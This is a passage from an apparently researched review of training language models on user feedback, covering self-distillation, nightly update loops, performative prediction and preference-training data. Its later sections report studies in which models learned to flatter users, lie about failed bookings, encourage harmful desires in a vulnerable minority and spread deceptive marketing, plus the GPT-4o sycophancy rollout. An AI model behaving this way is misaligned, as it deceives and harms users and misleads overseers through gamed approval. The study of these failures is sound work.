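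| Model and type of case | Problems fixed without feedback | Problems fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, planted errors | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, planted errors | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, real feedback | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, real feedback | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then selected the cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. When Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the one with the fix in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and 34% of cases with real feedback. Gemini 3 Flash also judged less accurately on problems that it couldn't fix without help, even when another model had written the revisions. A model may therefore miss the same errors when judging as when writing. If so, a developer who relies on AI judges to decide whether user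 feedback is useful will most underestimate its value on the problems where the model has the most to learn.

The evidence is much stronger for planted errors than for real complaints. Human checks of whether a revision had fixed the problem gave a kappa of 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real feedback, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With real complaints, the test also measures whether the revision did what the user asked, even if the user was wrong. The experiment shows that a complaint can improve the answer it is about, but it didn't change any weights, so it didn't test whether training on complaints improves later answers.

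### Training towards the answer in hindsight

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, train a model on users' replies without labels, a reward model or a stronger teacher. Their method, a form of self-distillation, relies on the fact that a model can often correct its answer once it has read the user's reply. For each exchange, the training program goes through five steps:

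1. It takes the conversation so far, x, the model's answer, y, and the user's next message, o.
2. It adds o to the original request, with a note that this is a future message and should guide the answer.
3. It gives this longer input to the same model and calculates how probable each token of the old answer now is. The model doesn't write a new answer.
4. It gives each token yᵢ a score, Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens).
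5. It adjusts the weights so that, without o in the input, tokens with positive scores become more probable and tokens with negative scores less probable.

Suppose the model wrote "2 cups of flour" in a recipe and the user replied that she measures in grams. If the probability of "cups" was 80% without her reply and is 10% with it, the token's score is log(0.1/0.8), or −2.08. "Flour" is equally likely either way, so its score is zero. This method penalizes only the parts of the recipe that her reply made less likely, whereas a thumbs-down would penalize all of it. An unrelated reply, such as an arithmetic question, produces scores close to zero, so it barely changes the model.

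On average, the update has the same effect as reducing the KL divergence between the model's ordinary probabilities and its probabilities in hindsight. The approach is similar to Microsoft's method for moving a model's notes into its weights, but it uses the user's reply instead of the notes.

The note in step 2 is important because a complaint about cups is most likely to follow an answer in cups. Given the complaint, a model that only predicts likely text should therefore make "cups" more probable in the earlier answer. The method needs a model that uses the reply as guidance, which instruction training encourages. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the signal is weaker in models that are smaller or have had less of this training.

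Researchers trained four models on about 50,000 exchanges from 14,000 WildChat conversations, which other researchers had selected for containing feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chat answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but fell from 9.0% to 7.8% on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The gains for two Olmo 3 models were mostly small. When Qwen3-8B trained on randomly chosen conversations instead, its AlpacaEval gain shrank from 2.6 points to 1.4.

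The models didn't improve by imitating the old answers, which came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on those answers halved Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval win rate, to 18.9%. However, because the answers didn't come from the models being trained, the results don't show how the method would perform in a live product.

The method learned individual preferences quickly in simulations. Qwen3-8B simulated a user who liked short, casual summaries for beginners, and it also judged the results. After 50 exchanges, the trained Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 85% of the time, and after 200 exchanges more than 95%. When the simulated user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 exchanges, the model adapted to them. A model that adapts this fast is also easy to misuse. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish a helpful correction from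 an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

### Which parts of a reply should apply to everyone

One reply can contain several kinds of feedback. Suppose the recipe user writes, "You left out the yeast, I measure in grams, and what soup goes with this?" *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) labels such parts Fix, Spec and Null. The yeast is a Fix, something every valid answer needs. The grams are a Spec, an optional refinement that only some people want. The soup question is a Null, because it is a new request and gives no reliable guidance on the original one.

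Their system, SLIFT, uses a language model to split each reply and label its parts. It then uses LoRA to train two small sets of additional weights for that model. One set, the Generalist, learns from Fix parts by self-distillation, so that the model includes the yeast by default. The other, the Specialist, learns from Spec parts. It takes a request and the Generalist's answer as input, and either leaves the answer unchanged or prompts for a refinement, such as quantities in grams. The Specialist isn't told who the user is, so it can learn that certain kinds of request call for grams but not that this user wants them.

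In 15,000 real exchanges, Qwen3-8B labelled about 19% of the parts Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null. If these labels are roughly right, most of what users write in reply should not change how a model answers everyone. Similarly, when Don-Yehiya and colleagues filtered real complaints, they kept only 48% as relevant to anyone who asked the same question. They excluded complaints like that of a user who asked for a pasta recipe and said afterwards that it should be vegan.

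Treating the parts differently seems to help. On MemoryBench, which uses simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while self-distillation on whole replies raised it only to 49.6. Ministral 3 14B scored 53.2 with SLIFT, but only 51.1 when Fix and Spec parts went through the same training. Including answers that needed no change among the Specialist's examples was also important. After training on real feedback, Ministral scored 69.7% on IFEval with those examples and 57.6% without them, compared with about 66% before training.

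Tests with simulated users probably overstate what these methods can do. Li and colleagues had an AI annotator check whether feedback was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it identified a problem. The feedback passed all four checks in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones, and adjusting for differences in task type hardly narrowed the gap. After training on real feedback, Ministral's win rate on new requests from real users improved by only about one percentage point.

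### Training on what users keep

A developer can avoid interpreting replies by training on the user's own correction. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model that completes code for programmers at Tencent Cloud. When the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code on either side of the cursor. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, the system treats whatever is then in the gap as the right answer. A language model shortens this to the piece the programmer needed at the time, and further checks remove faulty code and material such as passwords. The completion model then trains on the result by supervised fine-tuning. About one example in eleven is empty, which teaches the model when to suggest nothing.

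More than 10,000 programmers used the product each day and sent an average of 273 requests each, or about 2.7 million a day in total. The main training set contained only 50,000 examples. Over five months, as the team improved the process, programmers' acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of their new code that came from the model rose less, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so the model was probably making fewer suggestions, or programmers were accepting shorter ones. Because these figures compare different months, changes in the programmers' work may explain part of the rise. Acceptance also rose among users outside Tencent, from 25.0% to 37.6%, which suggests that the model hadn't just learned the habits of Tencent's staff.

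After supervised fine-tuning, Echo's model is still a predictor, but it predicts the code that programmers keep. This code contains far more information than a rating, and programmers have a practical reason to get it right. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always good code, because programmers sometimes settle for a quick workaround. The team used fewer of the edits to which the model assigned very low probability, because many were large pasted blocks. This filtering may also discard useful lessons, since the model can assign low probability to an edit that contains something it hasn't learned.

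### Months of nightly updates

Most of these experiments used only one or a few rounds of training. Kongsilp ran 127 simulated deployments that lasted up to a year. Each day, a Qwen3 model with 0.6 or 1.7 billion weights attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night, a program used LoRA to train the model on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The main question was which judge would keep the model improving.

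Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop, and scored the model's purchases out of 100 for how well they matched requests. With a judge that knew the true results, the smaller model's score rose from 13 to about 62 in a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own attempts, its score reached 55 after a week but fell to 27 after two. Letting it read the user's reactions as well didn't prevent the decline. Five such runs lasted a year and ended at an average score of 5, while a run with the true results ended at 61.

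Kongsilp then gave the job of scoring attempts to a separate frozen model, which read the user's reactions but never saw the results. Three of five runs collapsed to scores of 3 or less on the first day. The night before, each had trained on one to three attempts in which the model bought nothing and the user politely gave up. In one of these attempts, the user said that was perfectly fine, thanked the model for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt its top score. From then on, these models learned almost entirely from failed attempts.

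The next version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. In tests on recorded reactions, it mistook only 1.0% of messages in which users politely complained or gave up for success, compared with 15.8% for its predecessor. After two weeks, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60. The fifth collapsed after training on a single message in which the user politely gave up. The stricter judge also rejected a lot of genuine approval and left the other four runs with about two lessons a day, a tenth of what the true results provided. By day 60, their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp doesn't know why. The shortage of lessons may have contributed, but models in an earlier experiment kept their gains for two weeks with even fewer.

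In another set of runs, the models handled customer service tasks from a benchmark called τ²-bench. Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, who couldn't see the database that recorded whether a task was complete. One customer asked the model to cancel all their flights. The model failed to do it, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed. The judge read such reactions correctly, yet 80% of the lessons it accepted came from failed tasks. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%.

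Bayes' rule helps explain this. Before any training, the judge found approval after 50% of completed retail tasks and 6% of failed ones. At those rates, if a model completes only 10% of its tasks, 5% of all tasks are approved successes and 5.4% are approved failures, so about half the approvals would reinforce failures. For a model that completes half its tasks, only about 11% would, even though users are equally honest in both cases.

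In airline tasks, approval was a misleading signal because it followed 6% of completed tasks and 30% of failed ones. Some of these tasks required the model to refuse a customer's request, which probably gave the customer little reason to thank it. Meta's hearts and the praise in LMSYS are also biased against correct refusals.

Even accurate lessons may reduce a model's performance if they are unbalanced. The larger model's overall success rate in customer service still fell from 23% to 13% when the judge knew the true results. About three quarters of the model's lessons came from airline tasks. Its success rate rose from 28% to 35% on those tasks but fell from 32% to 10% in phone support, which it never practised. The cause is uncertain because each condition had only three runs and there were no runs without learning for comparison.

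Across 97 two-week runs in the shop, a higher share of failures among the lessons went with a lower final score, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (−1 would mean this always held). Kongsilp calls this partly circular, because a model that has collapsed produces only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, since the models started at about the same level. Of 20 runs that relied on a separate judge of users' reactions, seven included a failure in the first night's training, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and the model in that run never learned anything.

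These results may not apply to commercial assistants. The models were tiny, all the users were simulated, and one author designed both the shop's users and the judges. The stricter judge's labelling guide included an example almost identical to a reaction that had caused a collapse. In the shop, the models mostly learned to complete a purchase. When they learned from the true results, they went from buying something in 19% of tasks to 99%, but their purchases matched the requests no better. A skill that depends on one simple habit may be unusually easy to lose.

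### Can users teach what they do not know?

Learning from users' reactions has worked best when users could see the result and had a reason to care about it. Programmers at Tencent and users of Cursor had to work with the code they kept. Meta's model learned about tone from users' heart reactions, since anyone can judge tone, but it didn't learn about facts from them. These companies also combined reactions with other checks. Meta used separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, Tencent filtered the code, and Cursor tested each checkpoint before release.

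A user's reaction can't show whether a task succeeded if the user doesn't know. If customers thank an agent equally often whether or not it cancelled their flights as requested, their thanks are not evidence that it did. Collecting more thanks or interpreting them more accurately doesn't help. The problem gets worse if the model learns to influence reactions, because a convincing false report can get more thanks than an honest admission of failure.

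Users can still help a model learn something they don't know themselves. Someone who can't repair a program can report that it crashed, and the model may already be able to repair it. In one of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B fixed 49% of planted errors without feedback and 60% when told only that something was wrong. Users also know different things, so one programmer's correction can teach a model something that another programmer needs.

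Later events can reveal failures that the user didn't know about when they said thank you. Kongsilp proposes training on actions that may reflect these failures, such as returning a purchase or cancelling a booking. These signals arrive late and have their own biases. A customer may return a well-chosen gift, or keep a poor one because returning it is too much trouble. If the user never sees the error, the developer needs another source of information, such as a test, an expert or the database that records whether the agent cancelled the flights.

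## What happens when a model influences the feedback it is trained on

Users react to what a model shows them, so a developer who trains on their reactions is using data the model helped produce. Training on this data can improve the model, but it can also reward the model for changing its users or for pleasing them in ways that harm them.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied such loops for predictive models in general. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. For instance, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. If D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with weights θ, the model's performative risk is its average loss on those data:

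PR(θ) = average of loss(z, θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

Developers can't easily minimise this, because they don't know how the data would change with the model. They usually retrain instead, choosing the weights with the lowest loss on the data that the last version produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average of loss(z, θ), with z drawn from D(θₜ)

If retraining gives back the same weights, the model is performatively stable.

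*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) uses the example of a video site that predicts how long people will watch. Suppose people would watch a video for 1 minute on average if the site predicted 0. Each predicted minute adds half a minute to the average, because the site displays videos with high predictions more prominently. The average watch time is then 1 + f/2, where f is the current prediction. With squared error as the loss, retraining sets the next prediction to that average. Starting from 0, retraining repeatedly gives predictions of 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 2.

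When the model predicts 2 minutes, it is exactly right on average, and a test on fresh data would find nothing wrong. But people watch for the second minute only because the site predicted it, so the model has changed the behavior it is predicting.

If the average is α + βf, the stable prediction is α/(1 − β), and retraining reaches it only if β is between −1 and 1. With α at 1 and β at 1.5, successive predictions are 1, 2.5, 4.75 and so on, growing without limit. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that, for a suitably curved loss, retraining converges if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data.

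Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can restore convergence however strong the influence is. Adding f² to the loss in the last example makes the prediction settle at 2, but people would then watch for 4 minutes, so retraining is stable and the prediction is still wrong. In this simple setting, a developer can also measure the model's influence from three successive predictions. If they are 0, 1 and 1.5, the second change is half the first, so β is 0.5 and the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model is 1. The calculation fails if the influence itself changes between rounds.

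A stable model doesn't always have the lowest performative risk. Suppose the bank's interest rates cause a group of borrowers to default with probability 0.6 + 0.2f, where f is the predicted probability of default. Retraining settles on a prediction of 75%, which is correct and has an average squared error of 0.188. If the bank predicted 83% instead, about 77% would default. The prediction would be too high, but the additional defaults would lower the error to 0.183, because an outcome becomes easier to predict as its probability approaches 100%.

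### The incentive to change one's own data

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) investigated when a learning program would exploit an opportunity like this. One of its examples is a news service that scores its recommender on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by learning what its readers like, but also by making them easier to predict, either by changing their interests or by driving some of them away.

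An incentive can exist without the program learning to follow it. The video site's retraining, for example, never compares the watch times that different predictions would cause. To test this, Krueger and colleagues had programs predict two random numbers that both averaged zero. The best prediction for each was 0, but predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other perfectly predictable in the next round. Programs given ordinary training did not learn to do this. They then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to predict more than 0.5 despite the immediate error, because copies that did so had easier data later and survived.

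In a simulated news service, the same selection method raised accuracy faster and caused larger changes in readers' interests and in who kept using the service. The researchers had built such changes into the simulation, so the result shows only that the method can increase them. They also tried moving each copy between separate groups of users so that it wouldn't benefit from its own influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

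A developer who chooses among candidate chat models by the ratings they receive could favour a model that influences its users, even if each candidate was trained to optimise only immediate reactions. A short trial, however, leaves little time for users to change.

### When users' tastes change too

Users' tastes can become fixed even when no program has the goal of changing them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which users pick their favourite among a model's outputs, the developer trains the next version on those picks, and users' tastes drift towards what the new version produces.

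Suppose users choose between two recipes at a time and start with no preference for grams or cups. Once their taste has shifted fully to one unit, they pick it over the other 88% of the time. If the model starts by writing 55% of its recipes in grams, it ends up writing only in grams, and its users come to prefer grams. If it starts at 45%, the same happens with cups. Users approve of the final model in both cases, so their approval isn't evidence that one outcome is better than the other.

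Adding data from outside the loop can prevent this. If a fifth of each round's training data is a fixed collection of recipes, half of them in each unit, the unit that led at the start settles at about 83%. If the fixed share is at least a third, the model returns to an even split wherever it starts. Wei and colleagues prove more generally that enough fixed data leads to a single outcome, but that outcome depends on the data the developer chooses and isn't necessarily good. An RLHF penalty for moving away from the original starting model may have a similar effect, but if the penalty is measured from the latest release, the reference point changes with each release.

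The analysis assumes that tastes drift, but nobody knows how fast this happens among chatbot users. Some drift is plausible, because biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions in experiments that Wei and colleagues cite.

### Which preferences count

If a system changes what people want, their later satisfaction is a poor measure of whether it helped them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health instead of encouraging better habits. She would then be satisfied with a result that might have horrified her at the start.

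In a second example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He would rate the first exposure at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who rates each further one at +100. Whether the system should expose him depends on whether his judgement before or after he becomes a believer counts.

| Whose judgement counts | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Exposes him, if it plans at least three steps ahead |
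| Bob's at the end | Exposes him, even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep him a believer if he began as one |
| Every possible Bob's, compared with doing nothing | Does nothing |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives and find that each either encourages undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be useful. They place RLHF for language models closest to the second row, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them.

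Planning fewer steps ahead would protect Bob in the first row, but it doesn't always help. Clickbait gets a click at once and loses the reader's trust later, so only a system that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. The numbers also don't determine which influence is legitimate. The same −100 and +100 could describe someone who dreads a first exercise class and then loves the rest, and many people would want an assistant to encourage that person to go.

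### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented commercial case of user approval helping to make a model worse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

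According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A small change in how the signals are weighted could be enough to make a flattering answer score higher than a candid one. As an invented example, suppose the main signal scores the candid answer 1 point higher, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the thumbs signal 20%, the candid answer leads by 0.4 points. At 60% and 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

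Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and hadn't explicitly asked the testers to look for it. The company gave more weight to the favourable numbers than to the testers' impressions and released the update.

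OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and on Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version.

The following day the company published OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), which blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The fuller account of 2 May called the launch the wrong decision and promised further changes:

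- problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a launch even when user trials look good
- tests for sycophancy become part of the release process
- hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision
- volunteers may try some models in an extra "alpha" phase before launch
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations

The case shows how one bias can get through both training and the trial before release. Users' approval helped train the model and then helped justify releasing it, so the trial was a poor check on the training.

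The case doesn't establish how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It reported no comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs reward. The case also involves only one update, so it isn't evidence that sycophancy grows over repeated rounds of training on users' reactions.

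### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested repeated training on simulated users' ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models rated the conversations on the users' behalf, and the researchers trained the model on the best and worst conversations using KTO. They covered four kinds of use, with 128,000 different opening situations.

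| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a trip | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | To lie about it or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | The user taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

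The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the initial experiments, every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic, so the researchers reran the therapy setting with a mix of users, most of whom rated harmful encouragement poorly. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to give harmful encouragement to those users and behave properly with everyone else.

Such a small group can matter because the model can tell its members from other users. Suppose harmful encouragement gains 1 point from a susceptible user and loses 1 from anyone else. Encouraging everyone would lose an average of 0.96 points per user. If the model can recognise the susceptible 2%, encouraging only them gains an average of 0.02, and other users' ratings don't penalise this. In most of the experiments, the model's input described these users as gullible or dependent, but Williams and colleagues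 report that the effect doesn't require such an explicit description. Paid labellers usually reveal nothing about themselves, so a model has less opportunity to target their weaknesses.

The researchers tested two remedies, with mixed results. Adding standard safety data to each round of training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of the filter was consistently best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned instead to talk users out of their trips, which was harder for the filter to recognise.

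Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem. Scores often stayed the same after training on ratings, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, they were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data improved some scores but did not make the model safer in the therapy setting.

Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, partly because doing so could harm them. They argue that their findings matter as long as a small minority of people would give such ratings. That is plausible for flattery and hidden errors, but some of the simulated users were far-fetched. The experiment also can't show how often a commercial feedback loop would produce the same behaviour. Similar results appeared with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion weights.

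In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later found a related pattern when they trained models to compete for sales, votes and attention from simulated audiences instead of individual users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. The models did this even when explicitly instructed to be truthful.

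### Evidence from real users

Studies of real people support one part of the mechanism, that they often approve of answers that may harm them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants talked to a sycophantic model or read about such a conversation. They trusted that model more and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

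Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes what seems to be the published version of this research, which appeared in *Science* in March 2026. Across 11 models, answers to personal dilemmas sided with the user 49% more often than people did. The 2,400 participants preferred flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right.

In the largest study of actual use, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, which could distort beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for such harm.

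In about 50 instances, people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, often to partners or relatives, and many soon regretted it. In about 50 others, users adopted elaborate false beliefs, and most still held them when the conversation ended. Ratings given during these conversations would not reflect the first group's regret, and users in the second group might even give high ratings out of gratitude.

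The study didn't train a model on these ratings, so it doesn't show that the ratings caused the behaviour. Potentially harmful conversations became more common in the rated set between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to any particular model, because the people giving feedback may have changed. The ratings do show that real users, like the simulated ones, sometimes approve of harmful answers.

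### Whether real users expose the faults

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacks easier to catch. This fits Cursor's own cases fairly well, because a programmer who needs working code has a reason to object to a broken tool call or a needless question. Jackson and colleagues also claim that a higher reward means a better model, but that depends on whether the reward captures what users want.

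The GPT-4o update partly supports them. Users noticed the excessive praise within days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". However, users in the small trial before release had seemed to like the same model. The problem was identified through public complaints and the company's own monitoring after launch, so an automated loop that used only the trial's measurements could have kept the update.

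People who dislike a model's fault may also stop giving feedback. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who noticed sycophancy, stopped conversing with the model and used it only for practical tasks. If enough people did this, a larger share of the ratings on personal conversations would come from those who enjoy flattery. Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service changed its readership in a similar way.

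Ratings can also miss failures that users don't notice or are too polite to mention. If a fault is pleasant, users may sincerely rate the response highly, and training on that rating can reward the fault.

OpenAI's promise to value long-term satisfaction could help with flattery that pleases users at first and later becomes tiresome, but it would help less when users become attached to a model. According to Telecinco's *OpenAI apaga ChatGPT 4-o, su modelo más polémico por ser 'complaciente'* (2026), OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users after many complaints about its removal, then withdrew it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Some users had cried and felt that they had lost a friend. They missed the model in general, not necessarily the April update, and may have had good reasons. But their loyalty would count as long-term satisfaction whether the model had helped them or made them dependent.

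A developer can instead test for sycophancy directly and act on the result even if users prefer the flattering answers. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports OpenAI's claim that it cut sycophancy by more than two-thirds between GPT-4o and GPT-5. According to Tom's Guide, the company also updated the free version of ChatGPT on 29 October 2026 to reduce flattery. To make such corrections, a developer must be willing to make a product that some users like less. But a lawsuit filed by Arizona's attorney general that month accuses OpenAI of concealing features that make ChatGPT sycophantic in order to keep people using it.

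## Which criticisms depend on a fixed training dataset

Some versions of preference training produce new data as they go, and others don't. This complicates the argument, often made by critics, that a language model must be out of date, stuck with old values, or unable to do better than the people who wrote its training text, because that text is fixed. Some of these criticisms also depend on something other than a fixed dataset.

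### What stays fixed during training

A pretraining corpus is fixed because the developer chooses the text in advance and nothing the model writes during training changes it. DPO on stored preference pairs also uses a fixed dataset. Other methods replace some of the data during training and keep the rest.

| Training method | Prompts | Answers | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on stored pairs | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
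| RLHF with one reward model | Usually fixed | New, from the current model | From a model fitted to fixed labels |
| Repeated labelling | Fixed or new | New each round | New each round |
| Verifiable rewards | Usually fixed | New, from the current model | From a test or a known solution |
| Cursor's online loop | New | New | New, from users |

In ordinary RLHF, the model trains on answers nobody has seen before, but everything it learns about people's preferences comes from labels that may be months old.

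### Whether new answers help

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested whether new answers help when the labels stay the same. A model with 11 billion weights, used in place of people, labelled the pairs of answers in four public datasets. In the offline runs, a model with 770 million weights trained directly on those pairs with the IPO loss. In the online runs, the researchers fitted a preference model to the same pairs, then applied the same loss to answers that the language model wrote during training, using the preference model to choose the preferred answer in each pair.

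At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online runs generally produced better answers than the offline runs, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The researchers tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs, so extra tuning of the online runs doesn't explain the difference.

Tang and colleagues tested whether the online runs did better just because they saw a wider range of answers. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a model offline on them. This barely helped, except on Chatbot Arena data, where it came much closer to the online result. Light shuffling did no harm, so the answers apparently don't have to come from the latest version of the model. Training offline on answers from the finished online model didn't help much either, even though they were far better than the original ones. A plausible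 reason is that a model learns most from comparisons between answers it is currently likely to give.

The offline models did learn what they were trained to do. They picked the preferred answer in 60% to 70% of the stored pairs. The online models did so in less than 50%, but still wrote better answers.

Xu, Fu and colleagues found larger gaps in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024), but they changed the algorithm as well as the data. Their starting model, based on Llama 2 7B, gave safe answers to 41.6% of test prompts. DPO on stored pairs raised this to 55.4%, and PPO raised it to 99.5%. Much of DPO's shortfall came from stored answers that were unlike the model's own. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on safe answers from the dataset and ran DPO on its own new answers, which a reward model labelled. The safety rate reached 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two,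 though the answers were still much less helpful than PPO's.

On competitive programming problems, DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning even when it trained on new answers. Code Llama 34B solved 15.2% of the problems after supervised fine-tuning, none after DPO on stored programs, 3.2% after repeated DPO with new programs, and 22.4% after PPO. Test results provided nearly perfect labels, so DPO's poor results were probably due to the algorithm or its settings. PPO's results also depended on its settings. On another benchmark's introductory programming problems, a basic version of PPO cut the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%, while a tuned version raised it to 44.4%.

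Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). They used DPO throughout and varied how often they loaded the latest weights into the copy of the model that generated the answers. A program checked answers to math problems, and an existing reward model scored answers to chat prompts.

| When the answering copy of Llama 3.1 8B got new weights | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
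|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | – |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Offline training helped, but training on newly generated answers helped much more, especially in chat. In mathematics, though, results were just as good when the copy of the model that generated answers was updated every 100 steps instead of every step.

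Results from 2026 mostly agree. In *CroCo* (2026), DPO on another model's answers improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points, and often not at all, while DPO on its own answers did better in 10 of 14 settings. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains research agents on about 21,000 stored pairs to avoid the cost of online training. But those pairs come from the agent's own earlier attempts, so they resemble the first round of an online method.

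*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) reports an exception. A much smaller model supplied the labels, and training worked better on stored answers than on new ones. The stored answers resembled those the small model had learned to judge, and new answers are useful only if the labeling model can judge them reliably.

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) compared offline and repeated DPO from the same initial dataset, and repeated DPO performed better. They attribute part of its lead to its separate preference model, which learned the labellers' preferences more accurately than DPO does implicitly, so some of the advantage may not depend on new answers. When they used that model's probabilities as labels for the stored pairs, offline training performed about as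 well as repeated DPO and took about 42% less time.

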